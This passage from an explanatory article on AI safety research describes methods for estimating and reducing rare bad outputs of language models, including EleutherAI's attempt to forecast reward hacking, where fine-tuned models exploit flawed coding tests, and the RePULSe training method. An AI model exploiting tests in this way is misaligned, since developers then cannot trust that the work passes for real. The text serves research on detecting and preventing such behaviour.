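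A low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about a whole topic. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of harm for many prompts and using the distribution of those estimates to predict the highest probability among new prompts. If F is the share of prompts whose probability of harm is below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. The method predicted the results well on held-out prompts, but the random split appears to have put rewordings of the same requests in both sets, which makes prediction easier.

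### Forecasting exploits during training

EleutherAI tried to use importance sampling as an early warning of reward hacking. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on coding problems with exploitable tests and, at successive checkpoints, estimated how often it used other types of exploit. For the proposal, they trained a second copy of the model on exploits and had it write the first few words of the reasoning, and the model under study continued from there. The weight was the probability that the model under study assigned to those opening words, divided by the probability that the copy assigned to them.

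| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low. A developer who relied on it would expect a 0.015% chance of sampling at least one exploit in 51,200 responses, but at the measured rate, about 15 of those responses would be exploits. Later estimates exceed 100% because the formula doesn't cap the weighted average, so a few large weights can push it above 100%.

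The early failures have the same cause as those of the blunt proposal. The copy's reasoning usually included a stated intention to exploit the test, but at checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the actual exploits came from reasoning with no exploit-related words. The proposal almost never produced the reasoning that led to these exploits, which looked accidental, so they were missing from the samples, where they would have had enormous weights. The estimates covered only deliberate exploits, and a handful of successful samples often determined the result.

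At checkpoint 1, lengthening the opening from 5 to 100 words raised the exploit rate from 4.1% to 18.6%, but lowered the opening's average log-probability under the model being studied from −15.8 to −145.9. Small differences between the two models add up over a long opening, so the importance weights vary more and a few samples dominate the estimate.

The trend in the estimates can still be informative because the same omission affects every checkpoint. In the earlier example, if blunt answers became ten times as common in the target, the estimate would rise tenfold even though it missed the hedged answers. EleutherAI's estimates similarly tracked deliberate exploits, which were a minority of exploits at first but later became the majority. By checkpoint 44, only 17% of exploits lacked exploit-related words.

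The researchers used the slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would eventually exceed a rate of 10%. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a type that later passed 10% had a steeper slope than one that did not. The AUC was 0.90 using checkpoints up to about step 5 and 1.00 using checkpoints up to about step 13. With openings from an unrelated model, the AUCs were 0.63 and 0.82, respectively.

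This was an easy test. It had 16 cases, and eight of the ten negatives came from models that had not trained on exploits. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning, which gives a smoother learning curve than reinforcement learning. They conclude that the method can't yet certify that a training run is safe. It would also be a poor source of the starting probabilities that a simulator such as SimHack needs.

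### Training against low-reward outputs

A method that finds rare bad outputs could also help remove them. Wu and Hilton note that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them. This works only if the samples include the most likely failures, and EleutherAI considers its own method unsuitable for that reason.

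Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, propose a method called RePULSe that keeps searching for bad outputs as the model changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when it samples one. As training succeeds, this happens less and less often, so progress slows. RePULSe adds a term to the loss:

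loss = −(average of r under π) + α × (average of log π(y) under σ)

Here π is the model in training, α is the weight of the new term, and σ is a distribution that favors low-reward outputs:

σ(y) proportional to π(y) × exp(−c r(y))

This is a tilt of strength c with the sign reversed. Each training step treats σ as fixed, so minimizing the second term lowers the probability of the outputs that σ favors. For example, if a bad output has a probability of one in 10,000 and its reward is 6 below that of all other outputs, its probability under σ is 3.9% at c = 1 and 94% at c = 2.

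RePULSe samples from σ by training a second language model as a proposal and correcting its samples with importance weights. Training minimizes the KL divergence of σ from the proposal, which also determines how many samples importance sampling needs. The divergence in this direction is large when the proposal misses some kinds of bad output, so training encourages the proposal to cover all of them.

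In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of a list of offensive words. With standard reinforcement learning, this probability fell quickly and then almost stopped falling. With RePULSe, it kept falling to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

Rare outputs contribute so little to average reward that their probability can fall sharply with almost no reduction in that average. For the same reason, the standard objective provides little incentive to remove them.

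Larger tests used SmolLM-135M with responses of up to 20 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B with responses of up to 100. An output counted as bad if its reward was below −5 for SmolLM or −7 for Llama. RePULSe gave both models a better trade-off between average reward, minus the KL penalty, and the frequency of bad outputs on new prompts. For SmolLM, this held only where bad outputs were already infrequent. In a test with ten prompts, RePULSe also appeared to make the models more resistant to automated attacks.

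Each RePULSe step needs two sets of samples, one from the model and one from the proposal. To keep the total number of samples equal, Zhao and colleagues gave the model half as many updates as in standard training. This did little harm because the models were close to convergence, partly because of strong KL penalties (β = 5 for SmolLM and 0.5 for Llama). With weaker penalties, RePULSe performed much worse than standard methods that had made twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues also expect bad outputs to be harder to find when the starting model rarely produces them, since the proposal then has few examples to learn from.

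RePULSe finds bad outputs by their low proxy reward, so it can't correct errors in that reward. In the three-response example, the confident nonsense has the highest score, so the reversed tilt would almost never sample it. The extra training would mostly lower the probability of vague answers.
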